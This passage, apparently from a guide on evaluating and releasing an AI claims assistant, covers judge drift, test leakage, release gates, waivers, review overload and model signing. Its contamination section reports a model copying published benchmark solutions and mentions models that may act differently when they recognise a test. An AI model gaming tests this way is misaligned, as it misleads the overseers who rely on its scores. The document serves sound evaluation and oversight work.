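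*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. One model still scored 7.5 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of scaffolds. Liu and Han used mature programming products. They cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Better models may narrow such gaps, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested each model in seven scaffolds. Stronger models tended to vary less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but not on the share of tasks that earned full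 marks.

The insurer built its own scaffold for work that none of these experiments covered, so it cannot assume that the effect is small. It should record the whole scaffold. Before it attributes a two-point gain to a prompt edit, it should also rerun the old version unchanged to see how much the score varies between identical runs.

### When the judge model changes

The clarity score in the record comes from a judge model, also called a model grader. Suppose the provider retires that model in June and the insurer switches to its successor. Version 19 of the assistant then scores 81% for clarity, compared with 88% for version 14. The assistant may have got worse, or the new judge may be stricter.

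Changing the judge can greatly affect scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals. The new judge gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top-rated group changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five such updates to judges that marked essays. All five changed the judge's severity, but not in a consistent direction. On a standard measure of agreement in marking, Claude Sonnet improved from version 4 to 4.5, then got worse in 4.6.

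A newer judge model is not reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax releases as judges on four datasets and found no robust gain from one release to the next. The scoring standard can also change while the judge model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes imitating a silent policy change by giving a judge stricter instructions, which told it to choose the lower of two scores whenever it was in doubt. The record therefore needs the judge's instructions as well as its model ID.

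If the insurer kept version 14's transcripts, it can find out what happened by having the new judge score the saved answers, so that only the judge changes. If they now score 80%, the change of judge explains the drop, and the one-point difference between versions 14 and 19 is too small to mean much. Claims handlers should also mark a sample by hand, because this comparison does not show which judge is closer to human opinion. The insurer keeps both scores in the record, each with the judge that produced it. Without the transcripts, it would have to run version 14 again, which is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the hosted model.

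### When test items leak into training data

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. A high score may then come from memorisation, and the model may do worse on new cases. Public benchmarks are most at risk of contamination. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the code and solutions behind their tasks are older than the models they tested. They could stop a model from looking up the answers during a test, but they could not stop it from reproducing answers memorised in training.

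Looking up answers is easier to catch. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had fetched the published solution in 71% of early trials, and discarded those runs. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The record should therefore state whether the system had web access.

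Private test suites can leak too. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that turn logs of live conversations into training data and others that turn them into regression tests, so the same conversation can end up in both. The insurer does not train a model, but it sends every test task to its model provider, and the contract determines whether the provider may train on those tasks. Test items can also leak through worked examples in a prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one benchmark's official agent used examples that overlapped with the test items.

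To check for a leak, the insurer can write variants of its tasks with new names and amounts but the same rules. If the assistant gets 96% of the old tasks right and 84% of the new ones, memorisation is one explanation, but the variants may also be harder. To help tell which, the insurer can run both sets on an older model that cannot have seen either. If that model also does worse on the variants, they are probably harder. This check does not detect whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

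The suite should therefore include the date each task was written and a list of the companies that have received it. Results from leaked tasks can stay on file with a warning, but the insurer should not use them to compare models from before and after the leak.

### When someone edits the suite after a failure

Suppose version 15 of the assistant fails four tasks and its developers say that the tasks are wrong. They may be right. Dan and colleagues had to repair 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and remove another 89. In one task, the tests required a program to drop the ending ".app" from the names of applications, but the instructions omitted this requirement, so reasonable solutions failed.

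A team that examines only the tasks its system failed will mostly make corrections that raise the score, so it also needs to look for tests that are too lenient. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks because the tests failed to check part of the required change or checked incidental details. Their engineers clarified instructions but never altered a hidden test to match an instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, then had to solve the revised task from its text alone.

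The insurer can publish the corrected suite as version 7 and leave version 6 and its results in place. It should record a reason for every edit, and someone who does not own the release should approve the edit. It also has to test the old assistant on the new suite. Suppose assistant version 14 scores 93.3% on suite 6 and 96% on suite 7, while version 15 scores 91% and 94%. Version 15 does worse on both suites, but it would look better if its 94% on suite 7 were compared with version 14's 93.3% on suite 6. If the edit only deleted tasks, the insurer can recalculate both scores from the stored trials, but it has to run new trials for reworded tasks.

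### Whether to keep full transcripts

Regrading old answers and finding copied ones both require full transcripts, but these take up space and may contain personal data. UK AISI warns that Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, though the insurer's 600 transcripts would need only about 30 megabytes at 50 kilobytes each. UK AISI reports that removing repeated messages and improving compression made the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, with much greater savings on longer tasks. Running the tests again can cost far more than storing the transcripts. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

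It is harder to reduce the time people spend on review. Dan and colleagues had engineers review 200 suspect tasks, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. An organisation can limit this work by keeping full transcripts only for versions it seriously considers releasing, and by reading the failures but only a random sample of the successes.

The privacy objection is stronger. If the insurer builds its tasks from real claims, every transcript contains another copy of somebody's name, address and losses, and if it uses a hosted judge, it sends that copy to another company. When a customer asks the insurer to erase their data, staff have to search old test runs as well.

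Testing with invented customers avoids most of this. But invented customers tend to be tidier than real ones, so the suite may miss the confused messages and contradictory documents that cause trouble. Redacted transcripts of real claims keep these, but can lose the detail that explains a failure, such as two addresses that the assistant mixed up. If the insurer uses real claims, it should restrict access to the transcripts and delete them sooner. After deleting them, it can keep the score of every trial and still compare versions on the same tasks, but it can no longer apply a new judge or search for copied answers.

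## Release gates: how test results become a decision

An evaluation record may show that a new version of the claims assistant pays the right amount in 91% of trials, but someone still has to decide whether customers should get it. A release gate applies a rule to the stored evidence and returns one of three results. "Pass" lets the version continue towards release, "block" stops it, and "escalate" sends the decision to a person.

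### One change, from commit to promotion

Suppose the insurer introduces a gate when version 19 is in use and the test suite has grown from 120 invented claims to 500. A manager asks for shorter answers. The assistant once stopped mentioning exclusions after the same request.

The manager adds a line to the system prompt and commits the change to the code repository. This starts the pipeline, which builds version 20, calculates its hash and registers it as a candidate. Customers still get version 19.

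Quick tests come first because they take minutes and cost little. Ordinary code checks that the payment tool accepts the assistant's dates and that the limit is still 500 euros. The assistant also handles ten simple claims. If anything fails, the change goes back to the manager.

Version 20 passes, so the pipeline runs the full suite on versions 19 and 20. Payments are as accurate as before. But when a claim involves an exclusion, only 71% of version 20's answers mention it, compared with 96% of version 19's.

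A policy check then compares the evaluation record with the insurer's written conditions. One condition is that any version that mentions exclusions less than 90% of the time goes to the assistant's owner, the head of home claims. The owner reads twenty of the transcripts and rejects this version. The manager rewrites the line to ask for short answers that always state exclusions. This becomes version 21, which has to start again at the quick tests.

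Version 21 meets every condition. The head of home claims approves it, and the registry stores the approver's name, the date and the hash of the approved version. The pipeline then promotes version 21 by moving the alias "production" to it, usually for a small share of customers first. Only the pipeline should have permission to do this. Otherwise, staff can release a prompt to customers without passing the gate, as happened with Grok.

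### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing the conditions so that a machine can check them and stop a release. Nirujan and colleagues found that teams commonly use Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates such rules, and write them in its language, Rego. In plain English, the insurer's policy might read:

```
Release policy for claims-assistant, revision 4 (risk tier: high)

BLOCK     if any required result is missing or unreadable
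BLOCK     if the tested hash differs from the candidate's hash
BLOCK     if any trial paid more than 500 euros
BLOCK     if correct payments could be more than 2 points
          below the live version
ESCALATE  if fewer than 90% of relevant answers mention the exclusion
ESCALATE  if the change adds a tool or raises a payment limit
PASS      if no line above applies, and the owner has approved
          the version and did not write the change
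```

The first line makes the gate fail closed, meaning that it blocks a version when it has no evidence. A fail-open gate would let the version through if the judge model's provider had an outage and the clarity test returned nothing. It would also let the version through if someone deleted a test, because a deleted test produces no failing result. The policy therefore has to list the results it requires, since a gate that checks only the results it receives will pass a version that skipped the hardest test.

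*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that retrieve documents before answering, expresses this as a formal rule. Each metric is set to "observe", "review" or "block". A test case with no results is "not evaluable". A case that fails a blocking metric gets "block", one that fails a review metric gets "manual review", and only the remaining cases get "promote". Some failures, such as leaked personal data or a passage from the wrong version of a document, block the release even if the metric is set to "observe", so a mistaken setting cannot switch off the most important checks.

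A fail-closed gate also delays repairs. If the assistant starts paying the wrong people while the clarity judge is unavailable, the insurer cannot wait until the judge is working again. The policy can let staff switch the assistant off or return to an earlier approved version without new tests.

Teams will also want to reuse old results, since a full run after every small edit takes time and money. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) examines when a gate may accept an existing record for a new candidate. That depends on whether the team has declared every input that could change the result, and the study replays 714 public pipelines to investigate how often such declarations are incomplete. An incomplete declaration could let through a fault like the insurer's mismatched index. If the payment tests list the prompt and the model as inputs but omit the embedding model, the gate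 will accept old results after an engineer replaces the embedding model.

### Research designs, and how far anyone has tested them

Several recent designs extend the same idea to legal duties, including two that Nirujan and colleagues describe. In *From Policy to Pipeline* (2026), Butt, Iqbal and Arshad propose fail-closed promotion at five points: data preparation, training, validation, release and operations. A model moves forward only when the required evidence meets that point's rules, and the pipeline keeps the signed evidence. Only validation, release and operations concern the insurer, because it trains no model.

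Nweke and Yeng (2026) designed their O-C-K-E model for AI systems that check people's identities. It links each legal duty to a technical control, each control to a check that a machine can run, and each check to the evidence it produces. A duty to keep a human in charge of large payments, for instance, might lead to a 500-euro limit in the payment tool, a test that requests 501 euros, and a log showing that the payment was blocked. If the log is missing or nobody can verify it, the gate blocks the release. An auditor can also trace a log entry back to the legal duty behind it.

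Nirujan and colleagues describe how these two designs work but give no measurements of how well they work. Many of the studies they review propose an architecture or a prototype, and fewer evaluate one in a realistic production setting.

Risk-tiered gates require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. In a 2026 design by Eraganeni, also in the review, high-risk models need fairness tests, explainability checks and human approval, while low-risk ones go through a lighter process. The insurer could apply the full policy to the claims assistant and release a tool that drafts meeting notes after quick tests alone. The weak point is the choice of tier. A team in a hurry has a reason to call its system low-risk, so someone outside the team should choose the tier.

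*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) specifies the messages a gate exchanges with the pipeline. The pipeline sends the test metrics with the commit, the model's ID, the time and the name of whoever made the request. The gate returns "pass", "block" or "throttle", which limits the system's use. It also returns the reasons for the decision, each listing a metric, its value, the threshold and the rule applied, along with hashes of the supporting files and an audit number. The manager in the example would see that version 20 scored 71% against a threshold of 90%, not just that it failed.

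Catapang places three gates at each stage of a system's life: one for measured performance, one for legal and procedural duties, and one for carbon and water budgets. If a newly trained model produces too many toxic answers, the gate blocks it and restores the last approved snapshot, and a safety lead must sign off the repair. Catapang states that the design's error rates are untested, and sets out in advance how to measure how often the gates would block safe versions and pass unsafe ones.

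One of Catapang's examples shows why rules need exact wording. A chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another, a difference of 0.10. Catapang says a threshold of "greater than 0.1" would flag this result, but a program would let it pass because 0.10 is not greater than 0.1.

Two other designs have had some testing. Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) tried their Audit-as-Code system on representative AI systems and showed that one bundle of evidence could support assessments under several sets of rules. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) translated technical requirements of the EU's AI Act into executable checks. According to *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, they wrote 43 criteria in Rego and validated them on two enterprise deployments. Such trials can show that the rules run on real systems, but to measure how many bad releases a gate stops, researchers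 would also need to know which releases were bad.

Even a well-designed gate needs evidence that many teams do not collect. In a study that Nirujan and colleagues summarise, Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explainability. Developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely fairness measures or privacy settings. A fail-closed gate that required those rarely logged records would have blocked most of these projects until developers began keeping them.

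### When a difference in scores means something

Suppose the live version gets 92% of 500 claims right and a candidate, tested on a different 500, gets 90%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed 2-point drop, from a drop of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5. The candidate is probably worse, but it could still be better. To detect a true 2-point drop four times out of five, the insurer would need about 3,200 claims for each version.

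A paired comparison tests both versions on the same claims, which yields more information for the same effort. Suppose both versions get 448 of the 500 right and both get 38 wrong. Of the other 14, the live version alone gets 12 right and the candidate alone gets 2. The scores are again 92% and 90%. If the versions were equally good, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The drop is probably real. But if the versions had disagreed on 60 claims, split 35 to 25, the scores would be the same, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Because the scores can't distinguish these two cases, the gate needs each version's result on every claim.

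Some disagreements also come from variation between runs, so the insurer should put each claim through both versions several times and compare the two averages for each claim.

If a gate blocks a candidate only when a test shows a statistically clear drop, a team can get almost any candidate through by testing it on ten claims, because smaller tests are less likely to detect a drop. A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse. The insurer first chooses a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and the candidate passes only if every value in the interval is better than that loss.

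The insurer's policy sets the margin at 2 points. Suppose the two versions score the same on 500 shared claims and disagree on 20, with each version right on 10 of them. The interval is about 1.75 points either side of zero, so the candidate passes. Expanding the suite is worthwhile because a larger suite can narrow this interval. On the old suite of 120 claims, with four disagreements split evenly, the interval would be about 3.3 points either side, and the candidate would fail even though the two versions scored the same.

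The head of home claims has to choose the margin, because no statistical test can determine it. At 2,000 claims a month, a loss of 2 points means 40 more customers get the wrong amount each month, and the head of home claims must decide whether a benefit such as faster service is worth that. Small losses can also add up: if each of ten releases is 1 point worse than the one before, all ten may pass, and the assistant ends up 10 points worse. The insurer should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older result.

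### Rare failures and false alarms

A version that passes every test may still fail in use. If it fails 1% of the time, it has a 0.99^300 chance, about 5%, of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%, or 20 bad payments a month at the insurer. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The payment limit does not depend on these tests, because the payment tool enforces it.

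Adding gates, however, also blocks more sound versions. Suppose the insurer has twenty independent gates, each of which wrongly blocks a sound version 5% of the time. A sound version then has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of passing them all and a 64% chance of being blocked. If 10 of every 100 candidates are faulty and the gates catch 9 of those, they also block about 58 of the 90 sound ones. Only about one blocked version in seven is then faulty, and staff soon learn to assume that a block is a false alarm.

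Lowering each gate's false-alarm rate to 0.25% brings the combined rate down to about 5%, but the gates then miss more real faults unless the tests get larger. The insurer may be better off blocking releases on only a few conditions and just recording the results of the others.

Staff who distrust a gate tend to run it again. Suppose a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test. If its developers may run the test up to five times and keep the first pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and with ten attempts it is 89%. To prevent this, the policy should fix the number of trials beforehand and count them all, except for recorded technical failures such as a lost connection.

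Model graders add their own noise. Bena and colleagues, whose work Nirujan and colleagues discuss, found that model-based evaluation could give different verdicts depending on how equivalent prompts and examples were arranged. A release decision that relies on a model grader can therefore change even when the assistant has not. The insurer can score answers in more than one order and escalate those with differing verdicts.

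### Single-try and consistent accuracy

An average score can hide how often a system fails on a task it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same reasoning. Every model answered every question six times.

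Single-try accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A stricter measure is the chance that four answers drawn at random from a model's six answers to a question are all correct. If five of the six are correct, only five of the 15 possible draws avoid the wrong one, so the model scores one third. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 drawn answers are correct.

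| Model and reasoning effort | Single try | Four of four on one question | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

A gate that required 95% on a single try would pass Gemini 4 Carbon, although the model fails at least once in about a fifth of families. The two rows for GPT-6.2 Astra, which differ in reasoning effort, matter even more for a release decision. At lower effort, the model scores 2.9 points lower on a single try and 18 points lower on the strict measure. A gate with a 3-point margin on the single-try score might allow the switch to lower effort if the test were large enough. Anthropic made this type of change to Claude Code in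 March 2026. The effect depends on the model, and Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time. If its errors fell at random, its single-try rate of 97.8% would give only 70% (0.978^16), but its errors concentrate on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall, averaged over all 18 models, to questions a model always fails and half to questions it sometimes fails. A developer can study and fix a consistent failure, while an occasional one may need a second check before the assistant acts.

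Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their calibration models had failed, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The models had no tools, and 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image, an error that matters more for an assistant that assesses photographs than for one that reads policies. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points to refusals.

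The insurer can still copy the method by writing each claim in four variants, which form a family, and running every variant more than once. The strict measure, the share of families with no failures, needs more data because a single failure makes the whole family count as failed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the margin of error is 1.5 points for accuracy on a single try and 4.3 points for the share of perfect families. A gate could require a high share of perfect families for simple claims, where customers reasonably expect no mistakes, and use average accuracy for difficult ones.

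### Waivers and separation of duties

Sometimes an organisation has good reason to release a version that fails a condition. Suppose the assistant is giving storm victims an old telephone number for emergency repairs, and the corrected version just misses the payment margin. Further tests would take two days. The head of home claims can issue a waiver, a recorded decision to release the corrected version anyway.

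The waiver should name the exact version, the failed condition and its value, the reason, the person who accepts the risk, and an expiry date. It has to apply to that version only, because a waiver for "the payment test" would also cover every later version. It can also require extra protection, such as a temporary payment limit of 200 euros. The blog Unmitigated Risk recommends storing each exception as a commit with a reviewer, in the same system as the policy, so that an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day. A guide from the software company VirtusLab, updated in October 2026, calls for follow-up on logged exceptions within 48 hours.

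When a waiver expires, the pipeline should enforce the expiry, for example by returning customers to an approved version or requiring a new decision from someone more senior. Otherwise the exception becomes permanent. The insurer should also count how often it waives each condition. If it waives the same one in eight of ten releases, either the threshold is wrong or managers are accepting a risk that they claim to reject.

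Lowering a threshold can have the same effect as a waiver without leaving the same record. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a gate's configuration, including its benchmarks, thresholds and rollout policy, is part of the software supply chain. A developer who changes "90%" to "70%" in the insurer's policy lets through version 20 and every similar version after it. The policy file therefore needs its own version history, and someone outside the development team should approve changes to it.

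Separation of duties means nobody can approve their own change. The insurer's policy enforces this for the owner, and the same rule should apply to waivers. Automated agents complicate this. If one agent on a developer's account writes a prompt and another approves it, the developer has done both jobs, but the log shows an author and a reviewer. VirtusLab's guide calls for each agent to have its own registered identity instead of using a developer's, which makes such cases easier to spot. The log should also record who controls each agent.

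### What happens when reviewers have too much to review

If the head of home claims spends three minutes on each of twenty transcripts, deciding whether to approve one candidate takes an hour. With the twenty noisy gates described earlier, about 19 of 30 sound candidates a month would need that hour of review only because they failed a gate by chance.

The best evidence on overload comes from code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell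 from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half of all changes still got human approval without comment. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these short-term signals don't capture undetected defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They also observe that a steady approval rate proves little once review has become more lenient. The study covered ordinary code review at one company. A head of claims who approves an assistant has a different task, but could just as easily start approving without reading.

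Evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research code on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed steady from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the most automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low in early 2024, so automation does not explain the whole difference.

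AI-written changes may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

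### Automatic blocking or human judgement

Software teams disagree sharply about whether people should review every change. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, and the other insists that people stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its coding agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

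Automatic blocking applies the same condition every time, regardless of deadline pressure. It also makes the organisation debate its thresholds in advance, when no particular release depends on the answer. But a rule covers only what somebody thought to measure. Paul and Nandy cite rebuilding a retrieval index as an example of a failure the rules never catch. If the insurer had had no test for exclusions, version 20 would have passed, while a claims handler who read five of its answers might have noticed what was missing.

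People can notice problems, but they get tired and apply different standards. Nirujan and colleagues note that technical staff may judge a system by its average performance, while business staff look at whether individual outcomes cross a limit that matters to them. They call for selective human oversight, but which cases should reach a person and who should settle disagreements remain open questions. Few of the studies they reviewed give a concrete way to assign that responsibility.

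Automatic blocking suits conditions the insurer can state in advance, such as missing evidence or a payment above the limit. People should decide when a change gives the assistant a new power or when someone has to accept a known loss. A reviewer should be free to stop a version that passed every test, but should need a waiver to release one that the gate blocked. Low-risk changes can pass automatically if staff review a random sample of them afterwards.

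The insurer can also check how well this arrangement works by submitting a version with a deliberate fault, such as a prompt that ignores the excess, every few months to a copy of the pipeline that cannot release anything to customers. If the gate passes the faulty version, the suite needs a new test. If the gate escalates it and the reviewer approves it, the reviewer probably needs fewer cases or more time for each one.

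## Provenance: proving that the tested version is the released one

A test result applies only to the version the team tested. If customers get different files, the result is not reliable evidence about what they are using, however good the tests were.

The released version can differ from the tested one by accident. An engineer may rebuild the claims assistant from the approved code on release day, and the build may pick up a newer library. An operations team may compress a model's weights after the tests to save memory. An attack can also change the released version. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how, early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to get into the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling hosted models, and published a version that stole users' cloud credentials.

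Provenance is the record of who built a file, how, and from which inputs. Combined with cryptography, it lets an organisation check that the files it is about to release are the ones it tested.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Suppose the insurer trains a small classifier to replace the rules in the assistant's personal-data filter. The classifier scores each sentence of a reply, and the filter removes any sentence that scores above a threshold. The insurer now has its own model weights to protect.

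Before the tests, the pipeline calculates the filter's content hash, a short string that changes whenever the file does. The live server calculates the hash again before it loads the filter, and stops if the two hashes differ. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Two different files could share a hash, but the function's design makes finding such a pair impractical.

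This comparison fails if an attacker can also change the expected hash. Someone who can swap the weights can often edit a hash stored next to them. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one. The check fails if the file has changed or if the signature came from a different private key.

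The person checking must also know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with a valid signature of their own. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets people sign with an existing login instead of guarding a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the command for checking a model takes as inputs the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms it.

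An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a named step on a named file. In the widely used in-toto format, it contains the file's hash and a claim about the file, called a predicate. After testing the filter, the insurer's pipeline could sign a statement containing the filter's hash, the test suite version, the result and the date. The release gate can then compare that hash with the hash of the files waiting for release.

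### A hash tree for the filter

Four things determine what the filter does and where it came from: the training data *D*, the training code *C*, the settings *S* and the weights *W*. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines them into one string. The pipeline hashes each part, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It then joins those two results and hashes them once more:

root = H( H( H(*D*) ‖ H(*C*) ) ‖ H( H(*S*) ‖ H(*W*) ) )

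Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means writing one string after the other. Suppose the insurer tests the filter with a threshold of 0.60, and somebody raises it to 0.90 before release, so that the filter removes fewer sentences. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the tree changes like this:

| Part of the tree | Tested filter | Released filter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | a41c | a41c |
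| Code | 77e0 | 77e0 |
| Settings | 2b95 | **d308** |
| Weights | e6f1 | e6f1 |
| Data and code | 5c3a | 5c3a |
| Settings and weights | 90d7 | **1be4** |
| Root | c82f | **46a9** |

The weights are identical, so a check of the weights alone would pass. But the root hash differs, and staff can follow the changed hashes down the tree to the settings file.

A tree also lets an outsider check one part without seeing the rest. An auditor who has the signed root and wants to check the settings needs the settings file, the hash of the weights (e6f1) and the hash of the data and code together (5c3a). The auditor can recalculate the root from these without the insurer having to share the customers' letters in the training data. In a tree over a million files, the auditor would need only about 20 hashes to check one of them.

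However, the root does not show that this code and this data produced these weights. Someone could put unrelated weights in the same folder and still calculate a valid root. To connect the weights to the training run, the insurer needs a statement from the system that carried out the run.

### What the current standards cover

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. According to OpenSSF, the signature file lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and a single signature covers the whole list. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the list is an in-toto statement, stored in an envelope with its signature. A valid OMS signature shows who signed the bundle and that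 nobody has changed it since.

The software for making these signatures reached version 1.0 after a collaboration between Sigstore, OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The package page for a later release, *model-signing 1.1.1*, lists support for keys kept in hardware devices. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (July 2026) discussed using the format for datasets and agent workflows as well.

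SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals with how somebody built a file. Its current version is 1.2, according to SLSA. SLSA's *Build* grades the process at four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | A record of how the build happened | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong code |
| Build L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Changes to the files after the build |
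| Build L3 | A hardened build platform | Interference during the build |

SLSA Level 2 would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised pipeline can add malicious code and still produce valid signatures, because the legitimate build system made the file. Level 3 makes it harder to interfere with a build, but even a secure platform will build a package whose declared inputs include a malicious dependency. SLSA version 1.2 restores requirements for source code, which version 1.0 removed.

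An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or system, such as datasets, base models and software libraries. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of ordinary software. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). A list with a valid signature can still be incomplete, because whoever writes it can leave something out.

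These inventories matter most when someone finds a problem in a shared component. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. They add that model cards and bills of materials describe individual items but do not link them into the chain needed to trace affected models.

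There is little evidence on how many organisations sign their models. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* states that the company signs each model version with OMS. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that provenance data on Hugging Face was widely incomplete and that publishers rarely signed it. That study predates version 1.0 of the signing software, so it can't show whether better tools have changed the practice.

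### Does lineage need a blockchain?

None of these formats by itself shows whether someone has deleted a signed attestation from the folder. If the filter fails its privacy test twice and passes on the third attempt, a manager could delete the two failures and every remaining signature would still be valid. The standards community has not yet agreed how the documents should refer to one another. ralphbean, a contributor to a Sigstore discussion on GitHub, asked whether a model's OMS signature should include the hashes of its other attestations. Including them would make a deletion visible, but the insurer would then have to sign the model again after every new test.

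Another solution is an append-only log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so deleting a failed test changes the hash of every later entry. The pipeline should write an entry when a test starts, before anyone knows the result, because the hashes can't be used to detect a test that was never logged.

The insurer runs the log, so it could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. To make a rewrite detectable, it can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. If the auditor holds Wednesday's hash, nobody can remove the record of Tuesday's failure without causing a mismatch.

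Some researchers propose storing lineage on a blockchain instead. A blockchain is a log that several organisations copy and extend under shared rules, so none of them controls it alone. In a typical design, each training or testing step adds hashes of its inputs and outputs to the log, while the files themselves are stored elsewhere. A program on the blockchain can reject an entry that lacks a required approval.

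For one company, a blockchain adds little to a signed log with an outside witness. If the company runs all the computers that hold the copies, it can rewrite them all. A blockchain makes more sense when several organisations, such as competing hospitals that train on each other's scans, build a model together and none of them trusts another to keep the record. Even then, it preserves what each hospital entered and in what order, but doesn't check whether the entries are true. It also makes personal data hard to erase, which is one reason to store only hashes.

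As with release gates, there is little evidence from real use, although traceability and provenance are one of the main themes in the review by Nirujan and colleagues. A blockchain also doesn't solve the problem of how to describe AI lineage. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, in-toto and SLSA represent steps that turn one input into one predictable output. But a merged model has several parents, and training gives a different result each time. They argue that lineage should also include policy decisions, such as changes to a release threshold.

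### What a valid signature leaves open

An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the hashes of the two files. If the same code and tools always produce the same file, a mismatch suggests tampering. This check rarely works for trained models, because the effects of small differences in the order of calculations on graphics processors build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights even without tampering.

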